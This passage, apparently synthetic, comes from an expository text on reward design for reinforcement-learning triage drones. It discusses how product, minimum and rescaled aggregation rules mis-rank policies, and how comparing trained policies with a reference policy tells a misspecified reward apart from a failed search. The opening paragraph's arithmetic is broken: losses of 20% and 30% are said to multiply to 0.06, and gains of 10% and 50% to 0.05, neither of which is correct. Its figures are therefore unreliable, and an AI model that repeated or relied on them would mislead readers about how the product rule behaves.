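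The product rule also requires positive scores, but rescaling can make them negative. The system measures each group's result as a percentage change from the default policy, so a group that loses gets a negative score. Losses of 20% and 30% multiply to 0.06, while gains of 10% and 50% multiply to 0.05. Unless the designer shifts the scores first, the rule ranks the candidate that harms both groups above the one that helps both.

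Percentage changes also don't show which group is worse off. If a poor group rises from 100 to 110 (10%) and a rich one from 400 to 420 (5%), the rich group has the lowest score, so the minimum rule would favor it next.

Another weakness of side-effect scores is that they depend on which candidates are being compared, because the system rescales them so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose candidate X has a gain of 0.3 and a shift of 0.2, while Y has a gain of 0.1 and a shift of 0.1. With only these two, X's side-effect score is 0 and Y's is 1, so Y wins by 1.1 to 0.3 once the gains are added. Adding a third candidate with no gain and a shift of 1.1 raises X's side-effect score to 0.9, and X wins by 1.2 to 1.1.

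### What better algorithms would fix

An optimist could reply that most of this is temporary, because welfare economics describes the best policy and algorithms keep getting better at finding it. Some evidence supports this. Good reward shaping raised the success rate in Devlin and Kudenko's work from 72% to 100%, and *ARMS* (2026), which presents a method for designing shaping rewards automatically, reports that more exploration makes agents less likely to settle early on poor behaviour. Better exploration would also produce more data on neglected classes.

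A better algorithm can fix neglect caused by missed equilibria or scarce data, but not neglect caused by discounting, by rewards that track the agents instead of the patients, or by rescaling that hides who is worst off. In those cases the wrong policy earns a higher reward, so a better algorithm will be more likely to find it. Neglect could even get worse, because a poorly trained fleet sometimes visits stable patients by accident, while a perfect optimizer of the weighted sum in the triage problem never would.

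### Telling a wrong objective from a failed search

When trained drones neglect a class, the designer can find out why by comparing their policy with a simple *reference policy* that serves the class, such as a dispatcher that divides treatments among the classes in the ratio 3:2:1. The designer runs both policies on the same simulated disasters and scores each with both the exact return used in training, including discounting and every added term, and the intended welfare function.

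| Higher training return | Higher intended welfare | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | The search failed |
| Trained | Reference | The reward misrepresents the welfare function |
| Trained | Trained | The welfare function itself may permit the neglect |
| Reference | Trained | The search failed and the reward is wrong, but the errors offset each other |

In the triage problem, suppose the trained drones produce service rates of (0.9, 0.29, 0.01) and the reference policy produces (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). If the training reward was the weighted sum, the trained policy scores 3.29 and the reference 2.8, so more training would not help the stable class. If the reward was the weighted sum of logarithms, the trained policy scores −7.4 and the reference −5.0. The reference then does better on the objective the drones were trained on, and the designer should look for a better algorithm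 or more exploration before changing that objective.

The reference policy must use only the information the drones have in flight. Otherwise it might earn a higher return by using extra information, and no amount of training could match it. A higher return from a reference that meets this condition proves that the search failed. A lower return doesn't prove that the search succeeded, because the reference may serve the neglected class inefficiently. The designer should therefore try several references, or shrink the problem to a few patients and compute the best policy exactly.

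Li and colleagues could run this test with their existing networks by scoring the network trained with the fairness term on the reward without that term. If it scored higher than the network trained on that reward, the low allocation rate for Black patients would be at least partly due to training failing to find a better policy.
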